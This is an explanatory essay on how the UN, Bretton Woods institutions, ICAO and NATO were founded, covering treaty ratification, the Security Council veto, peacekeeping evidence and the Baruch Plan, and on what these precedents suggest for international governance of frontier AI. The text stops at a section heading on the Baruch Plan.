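# What the UN, NATO, Bretton Woods and ICAO teach about governing a powerful new technology

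## The institutions of 1944 to 1949 and why people writing about AI cite them

Between 1944 and 1949, governments negotiated the treaties that founded five international organisations that still operate. The United Nations (UN) is the general organisation for peace and security, and nearly every state belongs to it. The 1944 conference at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, produced the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that run short of foreign currency, and the World Bank, which lends for reconstruction and development. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets technical rules for international flight. The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a military alliance of North American and European states.

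People who want international rules for artificial intelligence often cite these bodies to answer a common objection, that rival governments will never bind themselves over a transformative technology. A transformative technology is one that could change the balance of power or the economy as much as aviation or nuclear energy did. In the 1940s, governments that distrusted one another, some of them about to become enemies, agreed within about five years on shared rules for war, money and air travel. How well this example answers the objection depends on what they agreed to and which governments stayed out.

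### How a treaty comes to bind a state

All five organisations rest on treaties, and a treaty binds states on signature only if its text provides for that. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* sets out the usual sequence. Negotiators first adopt a text, which at an international conference normally requires the votes of two thirds of the states present and voting. States then sign it. If the treaty requires ratification, signing shows that a state is willing to continue and obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime, but does not yet bind it to the treaty.

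Ratification is the step by which a state consents to be bound. The gap between signature and ratification gives a government time to win approval at home, often through a vote in parliament, and to pass any laws the treaty requires. The state then submits its written ratification to a depositary, which for large treaties is usually an international organisation or the UN Secretary-General. The treaty enters into force, meaning it starts to bind, when its own conditions are met. Most large treaties require a fixed number of ratifications, and some also require ratification by certain states. Even then, the treaty binds only the states that have consented.

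The UN's founding treaty, the Charter, shows why these clauses matter. According to *Research note on the UN Charter*, a short history by van der Merwe and Hadshar for the research group Forethought, 50 nations signed the Charter on 26 June 1945, and it took effect on 24 October. It could take effect only after China, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had all ratified it, along with a majority of the other signatories, so either the Americans or the Soviets could have blocked it by refusing to ratify.

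A state can also join a treaty with a reservation, a statement that excludes or alters the effect of particular provisions for that state alone, as long as the reservation does not contradict the treaty's purpose. Many documents titled "declaration" create no legal duties, and governments often choose the word for that reason. Most international statements on AI so far are of this kind. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, names one partial exception, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. It opened for signature in 2024 as the first binding international treaty on AI, but had not entered into force by March 2026.

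The IMF, the World Bank and ICAO are specialised agencies of the UN. Each has its own treaty, members and budget, and is linked to the UN by an agreement under Articles 57 and 63 of the Charter. A deadlock at the UN therefore does not stop ICAO from adopting a safety standard. States can also join the UN without joining every agency. The Soviet Union was a founder of the UN but never joined the IMF, and it stayed out of ICAO until 1970. NATO is not part of the UN system.

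### Two kinds of promise about war

Under the UN's system of collective security, all members promise to act against any member that attacks another. Because the threat comes from inside the membership, nearly every state has to belong, and each government has to be ready to act against a friend or trading partner. Under NATO's system of collective defence, a limited group of states promise to help one another against attack from outside, so they need to agree on little more than which outside threats they fear.

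The Charter is a collective security treaty. Its Security Council, which began with 11 members and now has 15, can order sanctions or military action against an aggressor unless one of the five permanent members vetoes it. The North Atlantic Treaty is a collective defence treaty, and its Article 5 treats an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America as an attack on them all. The two can coexist because Article 51 of the Charter preserves a right of "individual or collective self-defence".

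### The League of Nations

Governments had tried collective security before, through the League of Nations, which came into being in January 1920. The League was largely the project of US president Woodrow Wilson, and its first failure was that the US Senate did not ratify the treaty establishing it.

The League's founding text, the Covenant, was part of the Treaty of Versailles, which needed a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. Republicans objected that the Covenant reduced American sovereignty and broke with the tradition of avoiding foreign entanglements. President Wilson, who had designed the League, asked voters for a mandate in the 1918 midterm elections, but his party lost both chambers of Congress, as van der Merwe and Hadshar recount. The Republican leader in the Senate, Henry Cabot Lodge, was prepared to ratify the treaty with reservations, chiefly that Congress would decide whether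 the country had any duty to defend another member. Wilson told his supporters to vote against the treaty with those reservations. In the final vote, in March 1920, senators favored it by 49 to 35, seven votes short of two thirds, and the League went ahead without the United States.

Article 5 of the Covenant also required most decisions to have the agreement of every member at the meeting, which in some procedures included the accused state. In September 1931 the Japanese army began seizing Manchuria, in north-eastern China, and China appealed to the League. The following month the League's Council voted 13 to 1 that Japan should withdraw by a set date, but Japan cast the opposing vote, so the resolution had no legal force. A commission of inquiry then took about a year to report. The full Assembly adopted its findings in February 1933, under a procedure that excluded the disputing parties'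 votes, and Japan quit the League and kept Manchuria.

Ethiopia is the more damaging case because the League's procedure worked there. Italy invaded in October 1935. Both countries were members, the League found within days that Italy had broken the Covenant, and some fifty states agreed to economic sanctions. But the sanctions left out oil, and a League embargo would not have bound American oil companies anyway. Britain and France did not want to push Italy too hard because they hoped to keep it on their side against Germany, and Britain left the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. Italian forces took the capital in May 1936, and the League dropped the sanctions in July. The League failed because the governments that could have stopped the war put other aims first, not because of any voting rule.

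After that, the League kept losing members. Germany had already left in 1933, and Italy followed in 1937. After the League expelled the Soviet Union in December 1939 for invading Finland, Britain and France were the only great powers still in it.

The people who planned the UN tried to avoid repeating the League of Nations' failures. Franklin Roosevelt brought Republicans into the planning early, and Harry Truman, who became president in April 1945, kept prominent Republicans in the negotiations so that the Senate would not reject the Charter as it had rejected the League's Covenant. The drafters also replaced unanimity with majority voting and gave only five states a veto. Van der Merwe and Hadshar describe the League as a very idealistic project and the UN as a mixture of idealism and pragmatism. Their note rests on about 20 hours of research and had no expert review, so such judgements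 deserve some caution, but the effort to win the Senate's support is hard to see as anything but pragmatic.

### From the Atlantic Charter to the North Atlantic Treaty

Planning for the new bodies began before the United States entered the war, and three of the founding conferences took place before the war ended.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 August 1941 | The United States and Britain issue the Atlantic Charter, a statement of principles that looks forward to a "permanent system of general security" without naming an organisation |
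| 1 January 1942 | The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China sign the Declaration by United Nations, the wartime alliance that gives the later body its name; 22 more states sign the next day |
| 30 October 1943 | In the Moscow Declaration the same four powers first commit themselves to a general international organisation |
| 1–22 July 1944 | IMF and World Bank: 44 states agree on the founding texts at Bretton Woods |
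| 21 August – 7 October 1944 | The four powers produce what is in effect the first draft of the UN Charter at Dumbarton Oaks, in Washington |
| 7 December 1944 | ICAO: the Chicago Conference ends with the signing of the Convention on International Civil Aviation |
| 4–11 February 1945 | At Yalta, Stalin commits the Soviet Union to joining the UN and demands a great-power veto |
| 26 June 1945 | UN: 50 states sign the Charter in San Francisco; it enters into force on 24 October |
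| 27 December 1945 | The IMF and World Bank agreements enter into force |
| June 1946 | The United States presents the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union opposes and which never takes effect |
| 4 April 1947 | The Chicago Convention enters into force and ICAO replaces a provisional body |
| 4 April 1949 | NATO: twelve states sign the North Atlantic Treaty in Washington; it enters into force on 24 August |

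The first nuclear test came in the middle of this sequence, three weeks after the delegates at San Francisco finished the UN Charter. Most of the negotiators had never heard of the atomic bomb, though people now cite the Charter as a model for governing dangerous technology.

### What writers on AI take from these bodies

The general argument is that states have governed global risks before. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the organisation that polices the ban on chemical weapons, made this argument in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (September 2026), citing nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as examples. Writers who cite specific institutions from the 1940s usually want to borrow one function from each.

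People writing about AI cite ICAO as a model for setting standards. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) outlines an organisation that would set international safety standards for advanced AI, help governments apply them and possibly monitor compliance. Its precedents are ICAO, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues acknowledge that AI may change faster than the standards can, and that it is unclear what would induce states to take part. Wallsten mentions another 2023 proposal based on aviation and shipping bodies, but doubts that templates from older technologies suit AI at all.

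Writers on AI tend to use Bretton Woods more loosely, to mean ground rules for a world economy that no country can manage alone. Greenspon (2020), in *Learning from the past for designing AI global governance systems*, includes the IMF and the UN among eleven examples of global governance and quotes the US Treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau, who told the conference in 1944 that international cooperation was the best way to protect national interests. The Regulatory Studies Center's *Toward a New Multilateralism for AI*, an account of the IMF's 2025 annual meetings, raises the prospect of a "Bretton Woods for algorithms" that would anchor rules for AI as the original did for finance. These comparisons have little to do with how the IMF actually operates, which is through subscriptions, votes and loans.

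The UN is useful mostly as an example of how to reach an agreement. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a collection of papers on whether governments should jointly build artificial general intelligence, treats the UN's founding as an important case study for any future deal on AI. NATO, by contrast, is useful as an example of a dozen states going ahead without waiting for everyone else to agree.

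Governments have now taken up the idea. In September 2026 the leaders of more than 30 countries, most of them European, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Frontier AI means the most capable general models at a given time. According to *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026), the call proposes exploring a new institution to set standards, make verification possible (checking that states or firms do what they promised) and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Komaitis would prefer a network of national institutes.

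### What counts as success

Citing only the bodies that survived flatters the record. The same few years also produced the failed Baruch Plan and a world trade organisation that never opened its doors. And survival proves little in any case, since the League lasted 26 years on paper. A precedent is worth more if it does well on four questions:

1. Did the states that mattered join?
2. Did the body do what its members founded it to do?
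3. Did it adapt when circumstances changed?
4. What did the founders give up to get agreement?

Which states matter depends on the institution's job. For air safety, they are the countries with airlines and busy airspace, and for frontier AI, they are above all the United States and China. The question about purpose is the hardest to answer because it depends on what would have happened without the institution. There has been no world war since 1945, but that may be due to nuclear weapons or NATO rather than the UN. An institution can adapt without changing its treaty. The text of the UN Charter has hardly changed in eighty years, but members now use it very differently.

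The questions about concessions and membership involve a trade-off, which Greenspon describes as being between compliance and depth, and comprehensive membership. A treaty that requires almost nothing of states can get almost all of them to join. The League's founders made mistakes in both directions. They let every member keep a right to block decisions, which weakened the Council over Manchuria, and then Wilson refused the reservations that might have brought in the United States.

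No institution of the 1940s fully succeeded, so the realistic standard is imperfect success. A body meets it if the states that mattered joined, even late, if it did a substantial part of its job and changed when it had to, and if the compromises made to reach agreement left its main function intact. The League of Nations does not meet this standard, although its work on health and refugees was good enough for the UN to continue it after the League dissolved itself in 1946.

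## The UN Charter and the great-power veto

Under the League's rules, almost any member could block a decision. The UN's planners wanted to limit that power to the few states whose armed forces the new organisation would depend on, so they created the veto. Nearly everyone with influence in 1945 expected the great powers to have one but disagreed strongly about how much it should cover. A small group of American and British officials had settled nearly everything else before most of the fifty signatories saw a draft.

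### Drafts in Washington and London

Leo Pasvolsky, an economist in the US State Department, began planning a post-war organisation in 1939, two years before the United States entered the war. The work stalled, then restarted in early 1942 under a special subcommittee that met 45 times in nine months, according to van der Merwe and Hadshar, who rely largely on Stephen Schlesinger's history *Act of Creation* (2003). Roosevelt received a preliminary draft in March 1943. By 29 December, sixteen months before the San Francisco conference, Pasvolsky's group had a text with the basic design of the UN: a small council in which four great powers held a veto over security matters, an assembly of all members, a secretariat with its agencies, and an international court.

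The main planners in London were Gladwyn Jebb, a Foreign Office official, and Charles Webster, a historian who wrote case studies of earlier great-power agreements for his colleagues. Jebb thought the League's design was close to perfect on paper, but that it failed because the great powers disagreed about essentials, which no institutional design could have overcome. Churchill mostly ignored the subject and occasionally derailed the work with a half-formed scheme of his own.

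Ehrhardt's 2020 study of the Foreign Office, which van der Merwe and Hadshar find convincing, shows that Britain contributed more to the Charter than American accounts suggest. Those accounts tend to credit Washington with nearly all of it. British officials decided several times to let the Americans take the credit, to keep American opinion behind the plan. China and the Soviet Union contributed very little of the text.

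### Dumbarton Oaks and the Yalta formula

American, British and Soviet delegations met at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington, in August 1944. For the last nine days a Chinese delegation took the Soviets' place, because the Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan and would not negotiate alongside China. The Americans brought by far the most detailed draft, so everyone worked from it. Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, later wrote that all the draft's essential points survived.

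The negotiators left two disputes unsettled. Andrei Gromyko, who led the Soviet delegation, wanted each great power to keep its veto even in disputes it was party to. The British and Americans replied that no state should judge its own case. The published proposals omitted the Council's voting rule. Gromyko also asked for a separate UN seat for each of the sixteen Soviet republics, a request that Roosevelt's officials kept secret because they feared the reaction at home.

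Roosevelt offered a compromise in December 1944, and Stalin and Churchill accepted it at Yalta the following February. The formula, reproduced in the State Department's diplomatic record, *Foreign Relations of the United States*, became Article 27 almost word for word. When the Council is trying to settle a dispute peacefully, any party to the dispute must abstain, even a great power. But any permanent member can veto sanctions or the use of force, even if it is the attacker. Stalin reduced his demand for sixteen seats to two extra ones, for Ukraine and Belarus, and Roosevelt and Churchill promised to support them.

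The founders knew in February 1945 that the UN could never use force against a permanent member. They accepted this because otherwise the Soviet Union, and probably the United States, would not have joined.

### Winning over the Senate and the public

Roosevelt and Truman planned the Charter's ratification alongside its text. In the autumn of 1943 both houses of Congress passed resolutions in favour of an international organisation, the Senate by 85 to 5. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a leading Republican and former isolationist, joined the delegation to San Francisco, and John Foster Dulles, the Republicans' main foreign policy adviser, went too. Roosevelt had begun seeking Republican allies earlier, over the conduct of the war. His secretary of war, Henry Stimson, was a Republican. *1945's Forgotten Insight* (Plesch and Weiss, 2015) describes how Roosevelt presented military aid to the Allies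 as a "United Nations" enterprise while Republican leaders in Congress were trying to cut it.

The State Department also ran its first big publicity campaign. It sent an eight-page pamphlet of the Dumbarton Oaks proposals to more than 1.25 million people and distributed a film about them. Private groups added to this. The Woodrow Wilson Foundation posted 318,000 copies of the text and nearly went bankrupt. Van der Merwe and Hadshar collect the poll figures:

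| Date | Poll result among Americans |
|---|---|
| December 1944 | 43% had heard of Dumbarton Oaks |
| January 1945, after the State of the Union address | 60% supported the San Francisco conference |
| February 1945 | 52% had heard of Dumbarton Oaks |
| February 1945, after Yalta | 80% supported the conference |
| March 1945 | 60% had heard of Dumbarton Oaks |
| April 1945 | 94% had heard of the conference |

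The campaign probably accounts for some of this support, but not all of it. Support jumped twenty points after Yalta, which was itself front-page news, and the Allies were visibly winning the war.

The Senate approved the Charter on 28 July 1945 by 89 votes to 2. The veto had made approval easier, because it meant that the Council could not order Americans into a war against their government's will. Article 43 also helped. Under it, each state would supply troops only through an agreement that it ratified separately, which largely met Lodge's old demand that Congress should decide.

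### San Francisco

The conference opened on 25 April 1945, thirteen days after Roosevelt's death. The delegates started from the Dumbarton Oaks text with the Yalta formula added, and each of the four sponsoring powers could block any amendment. The Americans were also intercepting other delegations' diplomatic cables, so they often knew what their counterparts would accept.

Most of the smaller states disliked the veto, and they sent the sponsors a list of 23 questions about what it covered. Before the sponsors could answer, they had to settle a dispute among themselves, because the Soviet delegation wanted to be able to veto even the discussion of a dispute. Truman had his envoy Harry Hopkins raise the matter with Stalin in Moscow, and Stalin gave way. On 7 June the sponsors issued a joint statement, which France endorsed. They accepted that no single state could stop the Council from discussing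 a dispute, but they claimed a veto over almost everything after that, arguing that an investigation or a recommendation might start a "chain of events" ending in the use of force. They also claimed a veto over the preliminary question of whether a matter was procedural.

Australia's foreign minister, H. V. Evatt, proposed removing the veto from the peaceful settlement of disputes. His proposal lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. Tom Connally, the Democrat who chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee, told the delegates they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they would also have to report that they had torn up the Charter. He ripped up his copy to make the point. The Yalta formula then passed by 30 to 2, with 15 abstentions.

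Plesch and Weiss (2015), in *1945's Lesson*, argue that the great powers did not simply dictate the Charter. They note that 19 Latin American states took part, along with seven from the Middle East, three from Africa and three from Asia. In their account, the Latin Americans shaped the chapter on regional arrangements, newly independent states and other opponents of empire shaped the chapters on colonies and trusteeship, and South American women led the effort to write sexual equality into the Charter. Private organisations, which the State Department had chosen for their views, won references to education and human rights and a formal role in consultations.

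Some of these gains mattered a great deal later, especially for decolonisation, but none changed the Council's voting rule. States that had not helped draft the text before San Francisco could add to it there, but they could not renegotiate its central bargain. Governments that join an AI agreement late should probably expect the same.

Article 51 is the partial exception to the veto. Latin American governments had agreed with the United States in March 1945 to defend one another, and they realised that under the draft Charter a single veto could stop them. Vandenberg took up their case, and the conference added a right of self-defence that states can exercise without anyone's permission.

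### What the main articles provide

Article 27 of the United Nations Charter gives each member of the Security Council one vote. Any nine of the fifteen members can decide procedural matters, such as the agenda. All other decisions need nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". Before 1965 the required number was seven of eleven. Article 25 requires UN members to carry out the Council's decisions, whereas the General Assembly can do little more than recommend, except on the UN's own budget and internal affairs.

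Article 43 was supposed to give the Security Council armed force. All members promised to make troops, assistance and rights of passage available to the Council under special agreements, which would set the number and types of troops and their degree of readiness. Members were to negotiate these agreements "as soon as possible". A Military Staff Committee, made up of the permanent members' chiefs of staff, would direct the forces.

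Article 51 preserves states' right to defend themselves, alone or with allies, after an armed attack "until the Security Council has taken measures necessary" to restore peace. States must tell the Council what they do in self-defence. If the Council is deadlocked, it takes no measures, so in practice the right can continue indefinitely.

Articles 108 and 109 govern amendments to the Charter. An amendment needs a two-thirds vote of the Assembly and then ratification by two thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Under Article 109, two thirds of the Assembly and any nine Council members can call a general conference to review the Charter. No permanent member can veto the call, but each can block any resulting amendment by refusing to ratify it. The smaller states also got a promise that the Assembly would consider holding a conference in its tenth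 year. In 1955 the Assembly agreed to hold one at a suitable time, but none has been held.

The permanent members can therefore veto any attempt to take away their veto. They have sometimes yielded on other matters. When the Assembly voted in 1963 to enlarge the Council from eleven members to fifteen, France and the Soviet Union voted against and Britain and the United States abstained. All the permanent members had ratified the change by August 1965. By then newly independent states made up a large part of the membership, and refusing would have been politically damaging.

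### How much a vote is worth

The Shapley–Shubik index measures the inequality in voting power between members. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published it in 1954 and used the Security Council as one of their examples. Suppose members join in support of a resolution one at a time. The member that turns a losing group into a winning one is pivotal. A member's power is the share of all possible joining orders in which it is pivotal.

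The original Council had five permanent and six elected members, and a decision needed seven votes. An elected member is pivotal only if it arrives seventh, after all five permanent members and one other elected member. Its chance of arriving seventh out of eleven is 1/11. There are 210 ways to choose the six members before it from the other ten, and only five of those include all the permanent members. Its power is therefore 1/11 × 5/210, which is 1/462, or about 0.22%. The six elected members together have 1.3% of the power, and the permanent members share the remaining 98.7% equally.

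To be decisive in the fifteen-member Council, an elected member has to arrive ninth, after all five permanent members and three of the other nine elected members. The same reasoning gives a probability of 1/15 × 84/3,003, or about 0.19%.

| | Council of 11, 7 votes needed | Council of 15, 9 votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Power of each permanent member | 19.7% | 19.6% |
| Power of each elected member | 0.22% | 0.19% |
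| All elected members together | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| One permanent member compared with one elected member | 91 to 1 | 105 to 1 |
| Elected members who can jointly block a resolution | 5 of 6 | 7 of 10 |

Enlargement brought in more states but barely reduced the power of the five permanent members. On this measure, it widened the gap in power between each permanent member and each elected one.

The ratio depends heavily on the method. The Banzhaf index ignores the order of arrival and counts the winning groups that would lose if a given member dropped out. For today's Council it gives 16.7% to each permanent member and 1.7% to each elected one, a ratio of about ten to one. Both indices assume that members behave independently and that nobody abstains, and neither is true. But by both measures, extra seats without a veto add little power, so enlarging an international body's board may do little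 to make it fairer if some members hold a veto.

### What could have gone differently

Van der Merwe and Hadshar think some kind of veto was close to inevitable. Congress insisted on one, Stalin would not have accepted an American veto without a Soviet one, and the four powers controlled the drafting. The delegates also expected the Council to command a serious army, and it is hard to imagine the great powers in 1945 giving a majority of other states the right to deploy it.

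Chance played a much larger part in who received a veto. Churchill pressed for France because he wanted a second western European power to balance American influence, and the French had to be persuaded to take the seat. At Dumbarton Oaks, Roosevelt suggested Brazil as a sixth permanent member but dropped the idea when the British and Soviets objected. China got its seat mainly because Roosevelt insisted on it, despite Churchill's doubts. These choices reflected the wartime alliance and the hopes of a few men in 1944, and Article 108 has protected them ever since. An AI treaty that gave permanent vetoes to the leading states of 2026 would have the same defect, and the ranking of states in AI could change much faster.

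Van der Merwe and Hadshar also suggest that the broad reading of the veto was partly contingent, because it grew out of habits the Americans and Soviets formed in the first couple of years. This seems less convincing. The Charter's text already covered "all other matters", and the sponsors had spelled out the broad reading before anyone signed. The United States also didn't form the habit in those years. The Soviet Union was vetoing applications for UN membership by 1946, but the United States did not cast a veto until 1970. Until then it could usually count on enough friendly votes to defeat a resolution without one.

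### Vetoes, missing armies and Uniting for Peace

The Soviet Union cast the first veto in February 1946, on a resolution about British and French troops in Syria and Lebanon. By 2020 the five permanent members had cast nearly 300, close to half of them Soviet or Russian. The United States came second, and used many of its vetoes to protect Israel. Britain and France did not use theirs for more than thirty years after December 1989.

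Counting vetoes is a poor way to measure the harm the veto does. Many early Soviet vetoes only delayed the admission of new members, a dispute that a 1955 bargain largely resolved by admitting sixteen states at once. Governments also often drop resolutions they expect someone to veto, and the count misses those. The number of resolutions the Council passed is a better guide, and it fits the view that the veto did most harm when the permanent members were already at odds. The Council passed about 650 resolutions by the end of 1989 and more than 2,000 in the next 35 years, under the same voting rule.

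Collective security never came into operation, and no state ever signed an Article 43 agreement. The Military Staff Committee reported in 1947 that its members disagreed about the size of the forces, where to base them and whether each power should contribute equally. By 1948 the committee had effectively stopped working. The Council has instead authorised willing states to fight under their own command, as it did over Korea in 1950 and Kuwait in 1990. That worked when a powerful state wanted to fight anyway.

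The Council could act on Korea only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting it, in protest at China's seat remaining with the Nationalist government in Taiwan. Once the Soviets came back, the United States looked for a way around the veto. In November 1950 the Assembly passed the Uniting for Peace resolution. If a veto stops the Council from acting on a threat to peace, the Assembly can meet in emergency session and recommend collective measures, including armed force, but its recommendations are not binding.

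The General Assembly has still been useful when a veto blocked the Security Council. In 1956 Britain and France vetoed resolutions on their own side's attack on Egypt, and the Assembly met, called for a ceasefire and set up the first armed UN peacekeeping force. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine. A week later the Assembly demanded, by 141 votes to 5, that Russia withdraw, but Russia did not. Britain and France had backed down largely because the United States put heavy financial pressure on them, and nobody could do the same to Russia in 2022.

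Members have changed the UN in other ways without amending the Charter. They treat a permanent member's abstention as a "concurring" vote, which strains the word's ordinary meaning but has let many resolutions pass. The Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing in 1971, and Russia took over the Soviet seat in 1991. Since 2022 the Assembly has met to debate every veto, normally within ten working days, which makes a veto more embarrassing but does not limit it.

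None of the five permanent members of the Security Council has ever left the UN. The veto is a large part of the reason the UN kept its great powers when the League of Nations could not, but the UN cannot restrain them.

### Does peacekeeping work?

The Charter never mentions peacekeeping, which has become the UN's main military activity. Peacekeepers normally deploy with the consent of the parties and use little force. The best-known missions failed. In 1994 the Council cut its force in Rwanda to 270 people during the genocide, and in 1995 Bosnian Serb troops murdered about 8,000 men and boys from Srebrenica, a town the UN had declared a safe area. Researchers who compare many conflicts judge peacekeeping much more favourably.

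In *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008), Virginia Page Fortna compared civil war ceasefires after the Cold War that had peacekeepers with those that did not. She found that the UN tended to send peacekeepers where war was more likely to restart. After allowing for this, she estimated that they reduced the risk of renewed war by more than half. She also interviewed government officials and former rebels in Mozambique, Sierra Leone and Bangladesh about why they had kept or broken the peace. Peacekeepers seemed to help by making a surprise attack harder and by stopping small incidents from growing into fighting.

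Lisa Hultman, Jacob Kathman and Megan Shannon studied UN missions during wars. For a 2013 paper, they compared monthly figures on UN personnel and civilian deaths in African conflicts from 1991 to 2008. Their model predicted about 106 civilian deaths a month in a conflict with no UN troops and fewer than two with 8,000. In a 2014 paper on battle deaths in Africa from 1992 to 2011, they found that 10,000 troops were associated with a fall of more than 70%. Unarmed observers and police made no such difference to battle deaths, although police did help to protect civilians.

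These effects are large, but the UN does not choose where to send peacekeepers at random. In 2008, Michael Gilligan and Ernest Sergenti tried to account for this by pairing conflicts that had UN missions with similar ones that did not. They confirmed that missions help peace last once fighting has stopped, but found no evidence that missions shorten wars already in progress. This finding and that of Hultman and her colleagues can both be true, because a war can become less deadly without ending sooner. Still, the evidence that missions can keep a peace is stronger than the evidence that they can impose one.

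Later work has mostly supported the optimists. Håvard Hegre, Hultman and Håvard Nygård estimated in 2019 that spending $200 billion on missions with strong mandates between 2001 and 2013 would have cut major armed conflict by up to two thirds, compared with no peacekeeping, and saved 150,000 lives. Their estimate comes from a simulation based on the same kind of observational data, so it is open to the same doubts. A 2021 review by Barbara Walter, Lise Howard and Fortna concluded that studies using different data and methods had repeatedly found that peacekeeping reduces violence.

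A peacekeeping mission also needs the Council's approval, so the research covers only conflicts where no permanent member blocked one. It provides little evidence about wars that the great powers fight themselves. The UN has mostly been unable to stop aggression through collective action, as its founders intended, but it has turned out to be good at peacekeeping, which they did not plan.

### The UN in late 2026

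The UN's most urgent problem is money. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in January 2026 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned governments of "imminent financial collapse". In July the UN's finance chief said there was no cash for the regular budget beyond August, according to The Hitavada's *'UN risks going broke by Aug end'* (2026). The Assembly had just suspended a rule that made the UN return unspent money to its members even when it had never received that money.

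The United States owes most of the debt. The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026) puts American arrears on 30 September at $1.31 billion for the regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping. In October India's delegate said that all members together owed $1.46 billion and $4.1 billion, according to Rao's *India concerned over UN liquidity, high arrears* (2026). If the figures are comparable, the United States owes about nine tenths of the regular arrears and seven tenths of the peacekeeping arrears. American arrears for the regular budget had been higher in April, at $2.04 billion, and in July the State Department reportedly told Congress that it meant to pay $725 million of what it owed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026).

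Under Article 19 of the Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly if its arrears reach two full years of dues. The United States owes $4.26 billion, which is close to that level at current rates, although part of it is probably this year's bill, which would not yet count. Article 19 applies only to the Assembly, so the penalty would not affect the American veto in the Security Council.

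The UN has cut spending heavily. In a statement to a House of Representatives hearing, Yeo (2026) said the 2026 regular budget was $3.45 billion, down $270 million, or about 7%, with the loss of 2,900 posts. He called this the largest reduction in the UN's history. Guterres has proposed a further 1.2% cut for 2027, but told member states that efficiency could not make up for unpaid dues (Global Issues, *'Need for UN has never been greater,' UN chief says*, 2026). Eleven peacekeeping missions are still running, with more than 44,000 personnel. Their budget for the year to June 2027 is $5.1 billion, down from $5.4 billion, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).

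The United States has also been leaving parts of the system. It withdrew from UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, in July 2025 and from the World Health Organization in January 2026. That month President Trump told US agencies to stop taking part in or funding 66 international organisations, 31 of them UN bodies, including the climate convention and UN Women. The United States does not belong to the UN agencies for industrial development and tourism. The Congressional Research Service counts it as a member of the other 11 specialised agencies, including ICAO, the IMF and the World Bank, and it remains in the General Assembly and the Security Council.

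Guterres's reform programme, UN80, would not amend the Charter or change who holds a veto. It merges offices, moves staff to cheaper cities and reviews nearly 4,000 mandates that members have adopted over the decades. Governments broadly support it but disagree about its purpose. The Trump administration wants a smaller UN that concentrates on peace and security, while China and a group of developing countries say reform should put development first, according to the Congressional Research Service.

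The choice of Guterres's successor depends on that veto. Under Article 97 the Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Council's recommendation, so each permanent member can block any candidate. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led an informal Council vote in October, but two permanent members opposed her (Massoud, *Grynspan stays ahead in sixth UN Secretary General vote*, 2026). She led again in the tenth vote at the end of November, with 11 in favour and 4 against (the Greek news site Enikos, *ΟΗΕ*, 2026). Eleven votes would be more than enough if none of the four opponents were a permanent member. Guterres's term ends on 31 December. On 4 December the Council still had eight candidates and no agreement (Arab News, *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general*, 2026).

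## The UN Atomic Energy Commission and the Baruch Plan

Governments signed the UN Charter before the first atomic test, but within seven months they had asked the UN to deal with nuclear weapons. The General Assembly's first resolution, on 24 January 1946, created an Atomic Energy Commission. Every member of the Security Council had a seat, and so did Canada, which had taken part in the wartime bomb project. The commission reported to the Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, rather than to the Assembly. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), the Soviet Union had insisted on this.

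The resolution called for proposals to share basic science, limit atomic energy to peaceful uses, eliminate atomic weapons from national arsenals, and protect states that complied from states that cheated. The work was to proceed in stages, each building confidence for the next. The sponsors, including the United States and the Soviet Union, left open whether elimination or protection came first, and their diplomats argued about the order for the next two and a half years.

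### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

The American position began with a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, which handed the work to five consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency. The other members were Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, and three executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies. After seven weeks they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

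The consultants first considered a ban on bombs, enforced by inspectors, and unanimously rejected it. Most of the steps towards atomic power are also steps towards a bomb, so an inspector in a national plant would have to judge what its owners intend. A single uranium-enrichment plant of one type might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters. The consultants doubted that good scientists would take such dreary work, and thought that inspectors who did no research would soon know less than the people they were inspecting.

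Their alternative was to control uranium. It is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, so whoever controls it controls atomic energy. A UN agency, the Atomic Development Authority, would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, and do all research on atomic explosives. No state could legally do any of this. A national uranium mine would then be a violation whatever its stated purpose. The consultants called this a "red light", and other governments would not have to wait for proof of a bomb.

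States would keep the safer activities under licence, including medical tracers, small research reactors and eventually some power reactors. The power reactors were the weak part of the scheme because they relied on "denatured" fuel, which the Authority would alter to make it useless for weapons. The consultants admitted that a capable state could reverse the denaturing with effort, and Zaidi and Dafoe say that the kind the consultants had in mind is not technically possible.

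The Authority could not have defended its plants against the country they stood in, so the consultants wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among several countries. If one government seized those on its territory, other countries would still have theirs. This would have meant putting plants capable of making bomb material in the Soviet Union. The report did not set a date for the United States to stop making bombs, and Acheson's committee stressed that the American government would have to decide when to stop.

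### What Baruch changed

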